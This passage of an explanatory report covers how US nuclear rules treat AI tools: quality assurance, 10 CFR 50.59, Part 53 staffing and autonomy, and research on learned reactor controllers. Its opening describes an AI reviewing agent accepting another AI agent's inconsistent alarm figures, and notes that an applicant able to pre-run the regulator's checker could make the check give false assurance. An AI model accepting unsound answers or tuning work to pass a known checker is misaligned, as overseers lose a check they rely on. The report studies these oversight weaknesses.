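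Suppose the regulator's model catches 90 per cent of the errors in an application when its mistakes are unrelated to those of the applicant's model. One error in ten gets through. If half of the errors instead come from a flaw that both models share, and the regulator's model catches none of those, the share that gets through is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 55 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to common-cause failure in a pair of shutdown channels.

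The overlap could be complete if an applicant can run the regulator's checking software before submission. The applicant would correct everything the software flagged, so any errors left would be ones it had missed. NRC staff would find almost nothing by running it again, and a clean result could give them false confidence.

In Argonne's mock review, two agents appear to have accepted a doubtful answer. The imaginary application was for PRO-AID, the physics-based fault finder from the sodium loop test. The regulator's agent asked about its alarm settings. The applicant's agent replied that the chance of a false alarm was 1 per cent, that the monitor used a window of 100 readings taken one second apart, and that there would be fewer than one false alarm a day.

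Those figures seem inconsistent. If the monitor makes one decision per window, it makes 864 a day, and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would produce nearly nine false alarms. To stay below one a day, it could make a decision only about once every 14 minutes, yet the applicant's agent then said the monitor would detect a failing pump in about two minutes. The regulator's agent asked one follow-up question, about detection times and validation, and the exchange closed as resolved. Both rounds together took less than two minutes.

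There may be an innocent explanation, such as a rule that several alarms must occur in a row, but the regulator's agent didn't request one. The scenario was hypothetical, and the proposed system would let staff watch the log and step in. However, they would have to read the log closely to do so, and the system saves time by making that unnecessary.

Using a different company's model for the review would help somewhat, but models trained on similar text can still make the same mistakes. A stronger check is for the regulator's engineers to recalculate the most important results themselves, using the original design data and a different program.

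## How United States nuclear rules apply to AI

The NRC has no rule written specifically for AI tools in nuclear plants. The 2023 *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* notes that the rules did not explicitly address AI or autonomous control. However, the rules do cover the digital equipment that AI runs on, so a plant that wants to install an AI tool has to meet requirements that the NRC wrote for pumps, relays and ordinary software.

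Suppose a plant is considering three tools: an assistant that searches its records, a monitor that checks a cooling pump for wear, and a learned controller that adjusts the valves feeding water to the steam generators.

### Safety class and quality assurance

Plant staff first consider what each tool can affect. The assistant isn't plant equipment. The monitor need not be classed as safety-related even if the pump is, as long as staff still judge the pump by its required tests. Normal feedwater control is usually not safety-related either, because separate emergency pumps can supply the water, but a bad command from the controller could still trip the reactor.

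Safety-related work must meet Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50 (the NRC's rules are in Title 10 of the federal code). The appendix's 18 quality assurance criteria cover design, purchasing, testing, repair and records. Several are awkward to apply to a trained model.

Someone other than the original designer must verify a safety-related design, and later changes need controls as strict as those applied to the original design. Retraining a safety-related monitor would almost certainly count as a design change, so a plant couldn't let the supplier update the model automatically, the way many software companies now update their products.

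Purchasing is harder still because few AI companies have an Appendix B programme. A plant would usually have to buy an ordinary commercial product and "dedicate" it, which means identifying the characteristics that matter to safety and verifying each one. An inspector can do this for a bolt by measuring it and pulling a few samples until they break. But one of the most important characteristics of a learned monitor is how it responds to faults outside its training data, and the plant may have no examples of those faults to test.

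Even when Appendix B doesn't cover the assistant, it may cover engineering work that uses the assistant's answers. If an engineer takes a pump's required flow from the assistant and uses it in a safety-related calculation, a second engineer has to verify the calculation. Plants can either qualify design software in advance or check its results each time. Checking each time suits a language model better, because it can give different answers to the same question.

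### Changes without prior approval

The rule that lets an owner make many changes without asking the NRC first is 10 CFR 50.59. It requires approval if a change alters the technical specifications (the operating limits in the licence) or meets any of eight criteria. The criteria compare the changed plant with the one described in its final safety analysis report. The owner needs a licence amendment if the change would:

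- make an analysed accident more than minimally more frequent
- make equipment important to safety more than minimally more likely to malfunction
- more than minimally worsen the consequences of an analysed accident
- more than minimally worsen the consequences of an analysed malfunction
- create the possibility of a new type of accident
- create the possibility of a malfunction with a new result
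- exceed or alter a design limit for the fuel cladding, the cooling system or the containment
- depart from a method of analysis described in the report

Before using these criteria, staff screen the change to see whether it affects a function that the report describes. The feedwater controller needs the full evaluation because it affects such a function, unlike a document assistant or a monitor that only adds information.

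The controller's owner would struggle to meet the criterion on malfunctions, because nobody knows how to quantify an AI component's failure probability. NRC guidance from 2018 lets plants make a qualitative case for some digital equipment, based on its design features, the quality of its development and its operating history. Strict limits on the controller's output would count as a good design feature. But the controller would have no operating history in a nuclear plant, and reviewers couldn't inspect the trained model line by line.

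A learned controller can also cause failures with results that the plant's safety analysis doesn't cover. Suppose the analysis covers one feedwater valve failing fully open. Four separate controllers are unlikely to open four valves at once, but a single learned controller that operates all of them could. If the analysis never covered that event, the owner needs NRC approval or a good argument that the fault is too unlikely to consider, and that argument again depends on the missing failure probability. But if mechanical stops keep the four valves from letting in more water in total than one fully open valve, the existing analysis may already cover the result.

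This test could miss the turbine maintenance tool in the earlier illustration, which quadrupled reactor trips. Industry guidance endorsed by the NRC treats an increase of up to 10 per cent in an accident's frequency as minimal, so a quadrupling would need approval. However, if the safety analysis report does not mention how often staff service a particular turbine part, the change could pass the screening without anyone calculating its effect on trips.

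The Maintenance Rule, 10 CFR 50.65, covers non-safety equipment whose failure could trip the reactor. It requires the owner to monitor how well maintenance is working and to review the results at least every two years. Staff would probably notice any extra trips, but only after they had happened.

### When a monitor replaces a required test

Stricter requirements apply to the pump monitor if the owner wants to use it to do fewer tests. In 10 CFR 50.55a, the NRC requires plants to follow a code from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), under which important pumps and valves must be tested periodically. An owner needs the NRC's authorization to depart from the code.

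In *Technical Considerations in the Application of Advanced Condition Monitoring for Inservice Testing*, Godbole, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked through an example for the NRC, a leak in the thermal barrier of a reactor coolant pump. The thermal barrier is a heat exchanger that protects the pump's seals from hot coolant. They used a simulator of a generic pressurized water reactor to produce data for three stages in the life of the fuel. They then trained a neural network to estimate the leak rate, up to 50 gallons a minute, from 53 measurements, compared with seven in the NRC's recirculation pump study.

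Godbole and colleagues conclude that such monitoring can distinguish early wear from normal variation with a measurable level of confidence. But their network was trained on the same leak it was meant to detect, and all the data came from a simulator. The report also states that it does not establish or modify any NRC guidance, so an owner couldn't treat it as permission.

### Digital control and cybersecurity

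A learned system inside the protection system would face the strictest digital requirements. An engineering standard that 10 CFR 50.55a also makes binding requires that no single failure can prevent a shutdown, and that the redundant channels are independent of one another and of non-safety equipment. Owners of digital protection systems must also analyse what would happen if one software fault disabled every channel. No American plant appears to have applied to use a learned system in this role.

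The cybersecurity rule, 10 CFR 73.54, covers computers with safety, security or emergency functions, as well as supporting systems that could harm those functions if an attacker took them over. Plants commonly put the most important computers behind one-way links that only let data out. An AI pump monitor can receive data through such a link and run on a less protected network. An AI feedwater controller has to send commands back, so it belongs inside the protected zone with the valves, which in practice rules out running it on a supplier's cloud servers.

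Network barriers don't help if someone corrupted the training data before the model reached the plant. In May 2026, the NRC was looking for a contractor to map the cybersecurity risks of AI and identify gaps in its guidance, according to Washington Technology's *NRC seeks research foundation for AI regulation in nuclear plants* (2026).

### Inspection

The NRC checks most of these decisions afterwards. An owner must keep a written evaluation of each change it tests against the eight criteria and send the NRC a summary at least every two years. Inspectors examine a sample of the evaluations and of the changes the owner screened out as not needing one. An AI tool screened out this way doesn't appear in the summary, so an inspector may never look at it unless it is connected with an event.

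In February 2026, the NRC's executive director for operations asked the commissioners to approve a more efficient inspection programme, as a 2024 law had directed (King, 2026, *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*). They approved the cuts described earlier. According to the NRC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the agency planned to continue discussions with inspectors in every region over the following year. Those discussions matter more if inspectors have less time to find AI tools on their own.

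The table gives the likely treatment of the three tools. The details would depend on the plant's licensing basis.

| | Document assistant | Pump monitor | Learned feedwater controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality assurance | Engineers verify any answer they use in safety-related work | Appendix B applies if the plant relies on the monitor to judge a safety-related pump | Outside Appendix B at most plants |
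| 50.59 | Passes the screening | Passes the screening if it only adds information | Full evaluation, probably a licence amendment |
| Other approval | None | NRC authorization if it replaces a test in the ASME code | Depends on what else the controller affects |
| Cybersecurity | Controls on which records it may hold | One-way link from the plant | Inside the protected zone |
| What an inspector would see | Mostly the documents that staff produce with it | Test and maintenance records | The written evaluation, and any trips |

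### The search for gaps

In June 2023, the NRC began to check whether its rules and guidance could accommodate AI. It hired the non-profit Southwest Research Institute, whose report appeared in October 2024. According to the NRC, the review covered its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides.

The institute started with the guides because they are often more detailed than the regulations. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the researchers checked whether a plant could use AI within each guide's scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow that use, and whether it gave enough help to evaluate it. They found potential gaps in 71 guides and sorted them into eight categories. They then looked for matching conflicts in the regulations.

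| Category | Potential gap |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | The wording assumes that a person performs a task |
| Special computations | Little help with judging a calculation that uses AI |
| Tests before operation | The list of systems to test may omit AI |
| Habitable conditions | Guides protect the air and temperature for a crew that an autonomous plant might not have |
| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | The wording assumes that people carry out routine tests |
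| Safety-related software | The guides are adequate but may need additions for AI |
| Radiation safety support | Some tasks belong to certified professionals |
| Training and human factors | The operator's role may change |

Implied manual actions are easy to overlook because the guides describe what an operator or technician does but rarely state that a person must do it. For example, when part of a plant's fire protection is out of service, the plant may have to post a fire watch, a person who looks for smoke and flames. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) examined a camera system that could take over this task and another that reads gauges, and compared both with the safety framework for digital controls.

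Whether a camera should count as a fire watch may depend on how strictly the word "watch" is read. A strict reading could block a system that sees a fire sooner than a tired person would, but a loose reading could let the plant remove a person who did more than the guide described. Someone walking past a pump to read its gauge may also notice a puddle, a burning smell or an odd noise. People notice these things without instruction, so there is no reason for the guide to list them. Comparing the camera with the written task would therefore miss what the plant loses by removing the person.

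Periodic testing has the most guides of any category. A technician might start a standby pump every three months, measure its flow and vibration, and compare the results with limits. Continuous monitoring by AI isn't necessarily an improvement on these tests, because a pump provides little data while it isn't running, and some faults show up only at startup.

A standard approximation shows how much the tests matter. If hidden faults occur at rate *λ* and the time between tests is *T*, the average share of time that the pump is broken without anyone knowing is about

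*λT* / 2

If a pump develops one hidden fault every ten years and is tested every three months, it has an undetected fault for 0.1 × 0.25 / 2, or 1.25 per cent, of the time. With a test every two years, the share rises to 10 per cent. To bring it back to 1.25 per cent, a monitor would have to reveal seven in eight hidden faults as soon as they occurred. A plant that wants to drop tests therefore needs to know what proportion of hidden faults the monitor detects while the pump is idle, which can't be inferred from its accuracy on a running pump. Iyengar lists a similar question among the NRC's current research projects: whether condition monitoring could replace quarterly tests of check valves, which let fluid flow in only one direction.

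Questions about training and human factors are less settled. If AI took over some of the operators' work, it is unclear whether training should cover only the controls people still operate, and whether the AI should have a switch that hands control back to the crew. Dropping a task from simulator training saves time each year, but the two decisions depend on each other because a handover switch is little use to a crew that hasn't performed the task for five years.

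The institute found that most regulations require certain actions to be completed but do not specify the role of humans. Most also leave the method of calculation open. Nuclear Engineering International reports two exceptions. The regulations call for physics-based models with particular features for emergency core cooling and for fracture toughness, which is how well steel resists cracking. A neural network trained to imitate such a model could help engineers explore designs, but couldn't replace it in the required analysis.

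This flexibility removes a legal obstacle to AI but does not show that any particular tool is safe. If a rule requires a plant to test a pump without saying who must do it, a machine may run the test. However, the rule gives the plant and the inspector no way to tell whether the machine ran it properly. In February 2025, NRC data scientist Matt Dennis described the regulations as flexible enough for AI but said the matter became more nuanced when someone had to verify a tool's explainability, according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI*.

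The institute recommended guidance on data quality, systematic testing that covers rare events, fail-safe design, and the testing and documentation of calculations. It also recommended studying other federal agencies' work and running a pilot programme. It used "fail-safe" to mean that a system should detect inputs very different from its training data, detect abnormal outputs, and stop errors from spreading. The anomaly detector in the NRC's pump study shows how difficult it can be to detect such inputs.

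### Nine options for guidance

An NRC working group then considered what to do about the 71 guides and reported on nine options in September 2025. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) divides the options into two groups.

| Preferred | Less desirable |
|---|---|
| A formal NRC technical report (known as a NUREG) | Revise the existing regulatory guides one by one |
| A research information letter, which passes research results to NRC staff | Rely on consensus AI standards |
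| Interim staff guidance for reviewers | Change nothing |
| A desk guide for staff | Start a new rulemaking |
| One regulatory guide for all uses of AI | |

The group based its ranking on the uses of AI it knew about and on how mature the technology was in the nuclear industry. Revising 71 guides separately would be slow, and the guides could end up treating the same problem in slightly different ways. Relying on outside standards also had a drawback, because the Southwest Research Institute had found that existing AI standards did not readily address the gaps.

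The group recommended that each specialist area choose the form of guidance that suited it, starting with topics where AI would affect regulated work, such as online monitoring. A desk guide, for example, might help inspectors but would not help a plant writing a cybersecurity plan. This approach lets the NRC move quickly where a need is clear, but a plant could have to piece together the agency's expectations from several documents, some of them written for NRC staff.

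Dennis acknowledged that without guidance, both the applicant and the reviewer find it hard to tell whether an application is complete. He recommended early meetings and shared drafts, and pointed out that the NRC had evaluated machine learning before. In 2000, for example, it accepted in principle a method of using online monitoring to reduce the number of sensor calibrations. Plants therefore have a precedent, although its techniques are much simpler than today's large networks.

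### A mock application

Argonne and Sandia national laboratories tried to find out what a complete application would look like. Researchers at Argonne played the applicant and prepared a safety case for PRO-AID, Argonne's physics-based monitor for finding faults, and researchers at Sandia evaluated the case. *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025), presented at an NRC workshop, describes the exercise. The exchange between AI agents described earlier also concerned PRO-AID but was separate.

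PRO-AID monitored the purification system of a sodium test facility at Argonne. Sodium-cooled reactors have to keep their liquid sodium clean because impurities can corrode metal and block narrow passages. A "cold trap" removes impurities by cooling some of the sodium until they turn solid.

As in the earlier sodium loop test, PRO-AID compared measurements with a physics model. Engineers first calibrated the model with data from the system and estimated the uncertainty in the model and the sensors. The software ranked the possible faults by likelihood, using any differences between the measurements and the model together with prior probabilities, which are estimates of how common each fault is.

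The prior probabilities can change the diagnosis. Suppose a blocked trap and a faulty sensor would explain an odd temperature reading equally well, and nothing else would. If the engineers assumed that sensor faults are four times as common as blockages, the software would give the sensor an 80 per cent chance of being at fault and the trap 20 per cent. If they assumed that both are equally common, each would get 50 per cent.

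Sandia's evaluation had two steps. The reviewers first rated the application on a four-level scale in each of five areas to decide whether it was ready for review.

| | Level 1: not addressed | Level 2: basic | Level 3: systematic | Level 4: comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Unknown | Low confidence, tested on a broad benchmark | Medium confidence, tested on the specific task | High confidence, tested with end users, strong estimates of uncertainty |
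| Bias and robustness | Not considered | Some consideration | Significant consideration, explained to users | Continuous testing |
| Transparency | Black box | Users have a rough idea of how it works | Users have a useful idea | Users have an accurate idea |
| Safety and security | Unknown | Known weaknesses, basic safeguards | Measured weaknesses, broad safeguards | Confidential, with high confidence in its integrity |
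| Usability | None | Basic | Intuitive and suited to the task | Adapts to the user and the task |

On this scale, a language model whose only evidence is a good score on general nuclear questions would reach Level 2 for performance. The NRC's experimental pump monitor might reach Level 3, because its developers tested it on the specific task, though only in a simulator. The scale measures how much an applicant knows about a tool, so an applicant could reach a high level by showing in detail that the tool performs badly. The scale works as a readiness checklist but can't replace the safety evaluation that follows.

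In that second step, the reviewers sent requests for additional information, as NRC staff do in a real review. They asked about the method, such as how the developers had divided their data between training and testing and how they had verified the physics equations. They also asked how the monitor's accuracy varied with each input and what happened without a faulty sensor.

Many of the questions were about use in the plant. The reviewers asked how the applicant would set the detection threshold and the prior probabilities, how good the performance had to be before deployment, how staff would decide that the model needed recalibrating, and how the monitor would fit in with existing maintenance procedures.

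Vilim and colleagues concluded that developers should plan for deployment while building a tool, and that regulators should publish their criteria in advance. They also warned that the best-performing AI model might not produce the safest system. A slightly less accurate monitor could be safer if staff can catch its mistakes more easily.

The researchers left a central question, how accurate a monitor has to be, for later work. They said the answer should depend on how the monitor affects the safety of the whole system, but they set no figure. They also picked a relatively easy case, since a reviewer can trace PRO-AID's diagnoses by hand.

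The researchers expected to publish a report in early 2026. They were still presenting a draft at an NRC symposium on 12 March, according to the agenda in NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*. The final version does not appear to have come out since.

### Grading the scrutiny

A separate NRC report, from February 2026, concerns how closely the agency should examine a condition monitoring tool. Iyengar summarizes its risk-informed graded approach, which uses four factors:

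- the risk significance of the equipment that the tool monitors
- what the tool does, from describing the equipment's present state to diagnosing a fault or predicting a failure
- what a failure of the tool would lead to, such as an incorrect action or a malfunction
- whether the technology is proven or new

For the first factor, the approach uses four categories from 10 CFR 50.69, a voluntary rule that lets plants adjust some requirements to the equipment's actual importance.

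| | Safety-related | Not safety-related |
|---|---|---|
| **High safety significance** | RISC-1 | RISC-2 |
| **Low safety significance** | RISC-3 | RISC-4 |

RISC-2 is valuable for AI because it identifies equipment that matters to safety although it lies outside the strictest class.

The extremes are easy to grade. A program that displays a RISC-4 pump's vibration and compares it with a fixed limit needs little attention. A new kind of neural network that predicts when a RISC-1 pump will fail, and so determines when staff repair it, needs a great deal. In intermediate cases, a reviewer has to weigh the factors against each other. For example, if a new kind of network makes recommendations about RISC-2 equipment and staff check each one, the reviewer has to decide how much the checking makes up for the novelty. Iyengar's summary gives no weights for these factors.

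The approach covers only condition monitoring, so it would not help with the feedwater controller or the document assistant. Iyengar lists ongoing research on a possible framework for evaluating machine learning that monitors passive components, such as pipes and vessels, with attention to autonomy, reliability and explainability. The NRC has also sought outside help with a risk-informed way to accept machine-learning monitors, according to OrangeSlices AI's *NRC RFI*.

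### The NRC's position in November 2026

On a page it updated on 5 November 2026, the NRC still describes its framework as "generally sufficient" for AI, with targeted areas where more clarification or guidance may help. Its pages now call the technology "super intelligence", following an executive order of 29 September 2026.

The NRC does not appear to have issued any AI guidance for plant owners since the working group reported. In November 2025 it planned to develop the regulatory framework further over the next 12 months. A year later, NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) lists three accomplishments: a steering committee, a public workshop, and a strategic plan for the NRC's own use of AI. NRC's *Research Information Letters* (2026) lists five letters for the year. Two cover the human side of remote and autonomous operation, and a third, which has no publication date yet, covers how to divide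 tasks between people and machines. None gives general criteria for an AI application.

For an owner preparing an application, the result so far is close to "change nothing", which the working group had placed among the less desirable options. The research reports still help owners see which questions NRC staff are likely to ask. But answering all of those questions would not guarantee approval, and a reviewer could not cite them as requirements to reject an application.

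The underlying rules may also change. Executive Order 14300, which set the 18-month limit on reactor reviews, also ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations, with final rules due in November 2026 (Clean Air Task Force, *Actions to Address Executive Order 14300*). *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (Marlin, 2026), a post on a forum for nuclear workers, describes a 550-page proposal on licensing, safety oversight and siting, with the final rule expected in December.

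## Reactors with remote or fewer operators

United States rules also set how many licensed operators an existing plant must have on each shift, where some of them must be, and how they qualify. Developers of small reactors want a few people to run several units, perhaps remotely. NRC rules that took effect in April 2026 allow this under certain conditions.

### Crews at existing plants

Part 50 of the NRC's rules requires a site with one running reactor to have at least two senior operators, who may direct others, and two other operators on every shift. While the reactor runs, a senior operator must be in the control room and a licensed operator must be at the controls. After Three Mile Island, plants added a shift technical advisor, who helps the crew recognize and diagnose unusual events.

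Under Part 55, each operator needs a personal licence. Candidates must have a medical examination and pass written and operating tests that the NRC administers and grades. They must also use the reactor's controls to make at least five significant changes to its power or reactivity. NRC (2001) amended the rules so that candidates could do some of this practice on a simulator of their own plant.

These requirements cost a small plant far more per megawatt. Keeping four operators on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes about 17 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and training. With that many operators, a 1,000-megawatt plant would produce 59 megawatts per operator and a 5-megawatt microreactor only 0.3. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* warns that operator requirements designed for large plants can become a primary driver of cost. A developer who wants different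 staffing under the older rules needs an exemption, according to an April 2026 article on Mondaq.

### Two classes of plant under Part 53

Part 53, the optional set of rules for new plants, took effect on 29 April 2026, as Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path* confirms. It divides plants by whether safety depends on what operators do in an accident. An "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility" needs them to act, and a "self-reliant-mitigation facility" does not. eCFR's *Part 53* (2026) sets five conditions for a self-reliant plant:

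- It meets the safety criteria without crediting any human action to control an accident.
- Its risk assessment shows acceptable results without human action.
- Its designers have not made any function required for safety depend on a person.
- Credible human errors can't disable its safety features, and equipment failures don't credibly require anyone to take over by hand.
- Adequate defence in depth does not require any important human action.

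The condition on human error would exclude a design that lets operators cut back emergency cooling the core needs, as the crew did at Three Mile Island.

The Nuclear Energy Institute wanted a time limit, such as 72 hours, after which a plant could rely on human action. NRC (2026) refused in its published reply to comments, because a plant must reach a defined end state without human action, however long that takes, and an arbitrary number of hours would not show that it can.

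A self-reliant plant can use generally licensed reactor operators. A general licence covers everyone who meets its conditions, so nobody has to apply. It takes effect once a person has completed the plant's training and examination programme and starts a job that may involve the controls. The plant sends the NRC a list of these operators once a year, and the NRC can suspend any individual's licence.

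| | Existing plants | Part 53, safety depends on operators | Part 53, self-reliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew size | Minimum set by rule | Set in a plan that the NRC approves | Enough people to monitor the reactors continually |
| Location | Control room | No fixed place | No fixed place |
| Licence | Individual | Individual, for six years | General |
| First examination | NRC administers and grades it | NRC approves it, and the plant may administer it | NRC approves the programme, not each examination |
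| Medical examination | Every two years | Every two years | None specific to operators |
| Practice at the controls | At least five manipulations | Amount set by the training programme | Amount set by the training programme |

The NRC estimated that general licences would save a plant about $2 million. In a submission, New York State objected to the new class of operator and asked for medical standards like those for other licensed operators. The NRC replied that less oversight was justified because these operators would have no role in fulfilling safety functions.

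Generally licensed operators must still decide whether equipment is fit for service, interpret reactor data, evaluate emergencies, shut the reactor down, direct maintenance staff and notify the authorities. No plant appears to be operating with them yet.

### Fewer people, farther away

Part 53 sets no minimum number of operators. If a plant depends on its operators, the owner must support the proposed crew with human factors analysis, which examines what people have to do and whether they can do it in time. The NRC rejected a request to require one manager with authority over each shift, calling the requirement too restrictive. A self-reliant plant must have enough operators to monitor its fuelled reactors continually, with someone responsible at all times. But the NRC says such a plant may or may not be continuously staffed, so the person monitoring it could be somewhere else.

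The NRC's *Part 53* page lists remote operation among the rule's main features. Operators must be able to start a reactor shutdown immediately from wherever they work. The draft rule required this only for generally licensed operators. The NRC extended the requirement to other licensed operators after a commenter pointed out that they might also work off site. Generally licensed operators must also receive reactor data and be able to send staff to the plant promptly.

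Remote operators need a communication link to monitor a reactor and command a shutdown. A link that works 99.9 per cent of the time is down for about nine hours a year. A self-reliant reactor should stay safe during those hours. At a plant that depends on operators, the same outage could prevent a protective action relied on in the safety analysis. The staffing rules set no reliability figure for the link, so an applicant would have to justify one.

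One operator may hold a licence for several sites, but a general licence covers only the facilities where the operator works. This is narrower than the airline model to which the law firm Pillsbury compares the rule, with operators qualified to run any reactor of a particular design. The NRC also rejected licensing by design for individually licensed operators, because two companies can run the same model with different procedures, training and operating limits.

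Part 53 does not cap the number of reactors per operator either. Suppose one person monitors ten reactors and each needs their full attention 1 per cent of the time. If the problems are independent, the chance that at least two reactors need attention at once is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ − 10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.0043

That is about 37 hours a year, which a colleague on call might cover. But a regional storm or a faulty software update could affect all ten at once. A staffing plan based on average workload would not account for this, so the NRC would need to ask how the crew would handle simultaneous events.

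### Autonomy and AI under the rule

Part 53's staffing provisions do not mention AI. They define automation as any device or system that partly or fully accomplishes a task, which covers both a thermostat and a neural network. One commenter complained that the draft focused too much on operators and ignored how automated future reactors would be. The NRC replied that the key aspect was whether safe operation relies on the operator, "not how autonomous the facility is."

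The NRC's position on software is less clear. Another commenter wanted the rule to list digital software and controls among the ways to protect safety features from human error. The NRC refused because it wanted highly robust protection, such as inherent features of the design. Yet the same document lets applicants meet the conditions for a self-reliant plant through automation, inherent characteristics or another method. The two replies are compatible if software can perform a safety function but gets no credit merely for replacing a person.

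The five conditions cover a plant's dependence on people but not on software, so a plant that relied on a learned controller in an accident might satisfy the wording about human action. But the controller would then be safety equipment, and the applicant would need evidence of reliability that nobody yet knows how to produce. Reviewers should at least know about the controller, because the applicant must explain how the plant divides safety functions among people, automation and passive features. The owner must follow the usual approval rules for any later change and also keep the design within the five conditions.

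Load following offers AI a more direct route into reactor control. A load-following plant changes its output automatically in response to an outside signal, for example from a grid operator. Under the older rules, anyone who operates equipment that may affect reactor power needs the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls. Part 53 permits load following if at least one of three safeguards can immediately refuse an unsafe demand:

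- a protection system with stricter limits than usual
- an automated control system
- a licensed operator

Software can therefore decide to refuse on its own. The provision does not exclude a learned system, but a few fixed limits on power and its rate of change would be much easier to justify.

A developer could also let unlicensed staff choose among preset operating modes, such as "half power". The NRC said this may be permissible if those staff don't operate the controls themselves and a licensed operator monitors the plant whenever their choices may affect reactivity.

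### Levels of autonomy

The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, published in May 2023, contains the scale of AI autonomy mentioned earlier. The plan calls the levels notional, so they are not licensing categories, and the examples below are only illustrations.

| Level | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: AI not used | People or fixed automation | A trip at a set pressure |
| 1: Insight | A person, with AI help that would not affect plant safety or control | A search of old training records |
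| 2: Collaboration | A person, who vets and carries out AI recommendations that could affect safety or control | Advice to reduce power |
| 3: Operation | AI, under human supervision | A learned controller that adjusts power while an operator watches |
| 4: Fully autonomous | AI, without reliance on human oversight | A system that runs the reactor and adapts by itself |

The plan distinguishes autonomy from automation, which follows rules that people wrote in advance. Training on data determines when an autonomous system acts and what it does. The plan warns that higher levels of autonomy may require greater regulatory scrutiny.

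A smaller crew is not evidence that a plant uses AI, because the scale and Part 53 measure different things. A self-reliant reactor with conventional controls could run with very few people at Level 0, while a large plant with a full crew could reach Level 3 if a learned controller adjusted its power.

The final Part 53 rule requires operators to monitor the plant continually and be able to shut it down, but they don't have to be on site. Operating a reactor without any human oversight would conflict with the monitoring requirement. At the draft stage, a commenter asked for an explicit statement that a human would always oversee an operating reactor as a last line of defence. NRC staff agreed that requiring licensed operators was important.

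These rules may change again. PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors* (2026) lists three later proposals that concern reactor licensing or operation. The first would simplify licensing for microreactors, with comments due by 15 June. The second is the broad revision of licensing, safety oversight and siting described earlier. The third covers licensing, decommissioning and operational oversight, with comments due by 9 November. None appears to have become final by early December 2026.

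### Experiments in reactor control

Researchers have tried neural networks for reactor control since at least the 1990s. *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (Lee, Roy and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work. Several studies used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, to make a simulated reactor follow changes in demand. They often reported better tracking than conventional controllers with fixed settings, but the simulations were simplified. Most researchers also trained and tested each controller for a single plant.

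Lee and colleagues wanted a model that engineers could adapt to different reactors. They trained a small language model with 360 million parameters in two stages. It first learned what valid control-rod commands look like, then which commands produce a requested change in power. A physics simulator called KOMODO carried out each command, and a run counted as a success if the final power was close enough to the target.

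The researchers trained versions of the model on different amounts of data and tested each in 2,000 runs. The model brought the power within 1 per cent of the target in 6 per cent of runs when trained on 1,000 examples, and in 92 per cent when trained on 100,000. With the larger training set, about 160 runs still missed that range, but none ended more than 10 per cent from the target.

The absence of large errors is encouraging but supports only a modest claim. Under the test formula for shutdown systems, 2,000 runs without a large error give 99 per cent confidence that the chance of a large error in any one run is below about 1 in 430. This limit applies only to conditions like those in the test.

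Control rods move in groups called banks. The training examples covered four patterns of movement in balanced numbers, but the trained model moved a single bank in about 95 per cent of runs, a tendency that nobody had programmed. Lee and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards physically robust strategies. However, the test scored only the final power, so it can't show whether the tendency would suit a working plant. Moving the same bank repeatedly could, for example, make the fuel burn unevenly.

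After further adaptation, the model succeeded in more than 94 per cent of runs on a second, simpler simulator. This is evidence that the method can transfer between simulators, but neither test involved a physical reactor. Each task was a single step, whereas a day of load following requires many adjustments, each starting from the result of the last. Lee and colleagues did not test sensor faults or abnormal operation. They present the model as a possible component of a system with independent monitoring and protection.

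The energy-system agent described earlier also worked with a reactor simulator. Purdue's remote power control used a physical reactor, though not necessarily AI. It was a very undemanding test because the research reactor's power is about 10 kilowatts, and a large power reactor produces roughly 300,000 times as much heat.

### Does passive safety make operator understanding less important?

Supporters of lighter operator rules have a strong argument based on physics. A day after shutdown, a 10-megawatt microreactor gives off only about 50 kilowatts of decay heat, which a suitable design can lose through its walls to the air without a pump. If that cooling works and nobody can easily block it, an operator doesn't have to diagnose a problem correctly within minutes to keep the public safe.

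Operators who do not need to act have fewer opportunities to make errors. One commenter on Part 53 therefore argued that simulator requirements were excessive for operators with no safety function. The NRC kept the requirements, but it lets generally licensed operators, unlike individually licensed ones, use a simulator to stay proficient.

However, passive cooling protects the public only while the plant still matches its safety analysis. Debris could block an air duct that the reactor needs only after a shutdown, and the blockage might go unnoticed during months of normal operation. Someone has to inspect the duct, understand why it matters and decide whether the reactor may keep running.

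Someone also has to find out why a reactor shut down before authorizing a restart. If a drifting sensor caused a learned controller to raise the power too far, restarting without correcting the fault could cause another shutdown, which would place another demand on the protection system.

The NRC still requires operators to have access to engineering expertise during all plant conditions, in case they meet a situation that their procedures and training don't cover. The engineer may be off site and answer by telephone, but must have a relevant degree or a professional engineer's licence. The Nuclear Energy Institute wanted to drop the degree requirement, but the NRC kept it, citing a 1989 policy that some people on each shift need to understand how the whole plant behaves.

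Responsibility also stays with people. Only individuals can hold operator licences, and the company answers for the plant as a whole. In an emergency, a senior or generally licensed operator must approve any departure from the plant's licence conditions in advance. The operator can base that approval on instruments and known limits without understanding every calculation inside a controller. But the approval isn't a useful check if the operator can't tell what the controller did or what state it left the plant in.

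Passive safety therefore weakens the case for a full crew at the controls of every small reactor. It gives engineers more time to understand a fault, which they may be able to do remotely. The owner still has to employ people who know the plant well enough to find the cause, and give them access to the records and equipment they need.

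## Rules in other countries and other infrastructure

Outside the American nuclear industry, governments have regulated AI in critical infrastructure in three ways. Britain and Canada set safety goals and make the owner of a nuclear plant show how it meets them. The European Union and South Korea list high-risk uses of AI and attach duties to them. American rules for other infrastructure combine a few narrow duties with voluntary guidance.

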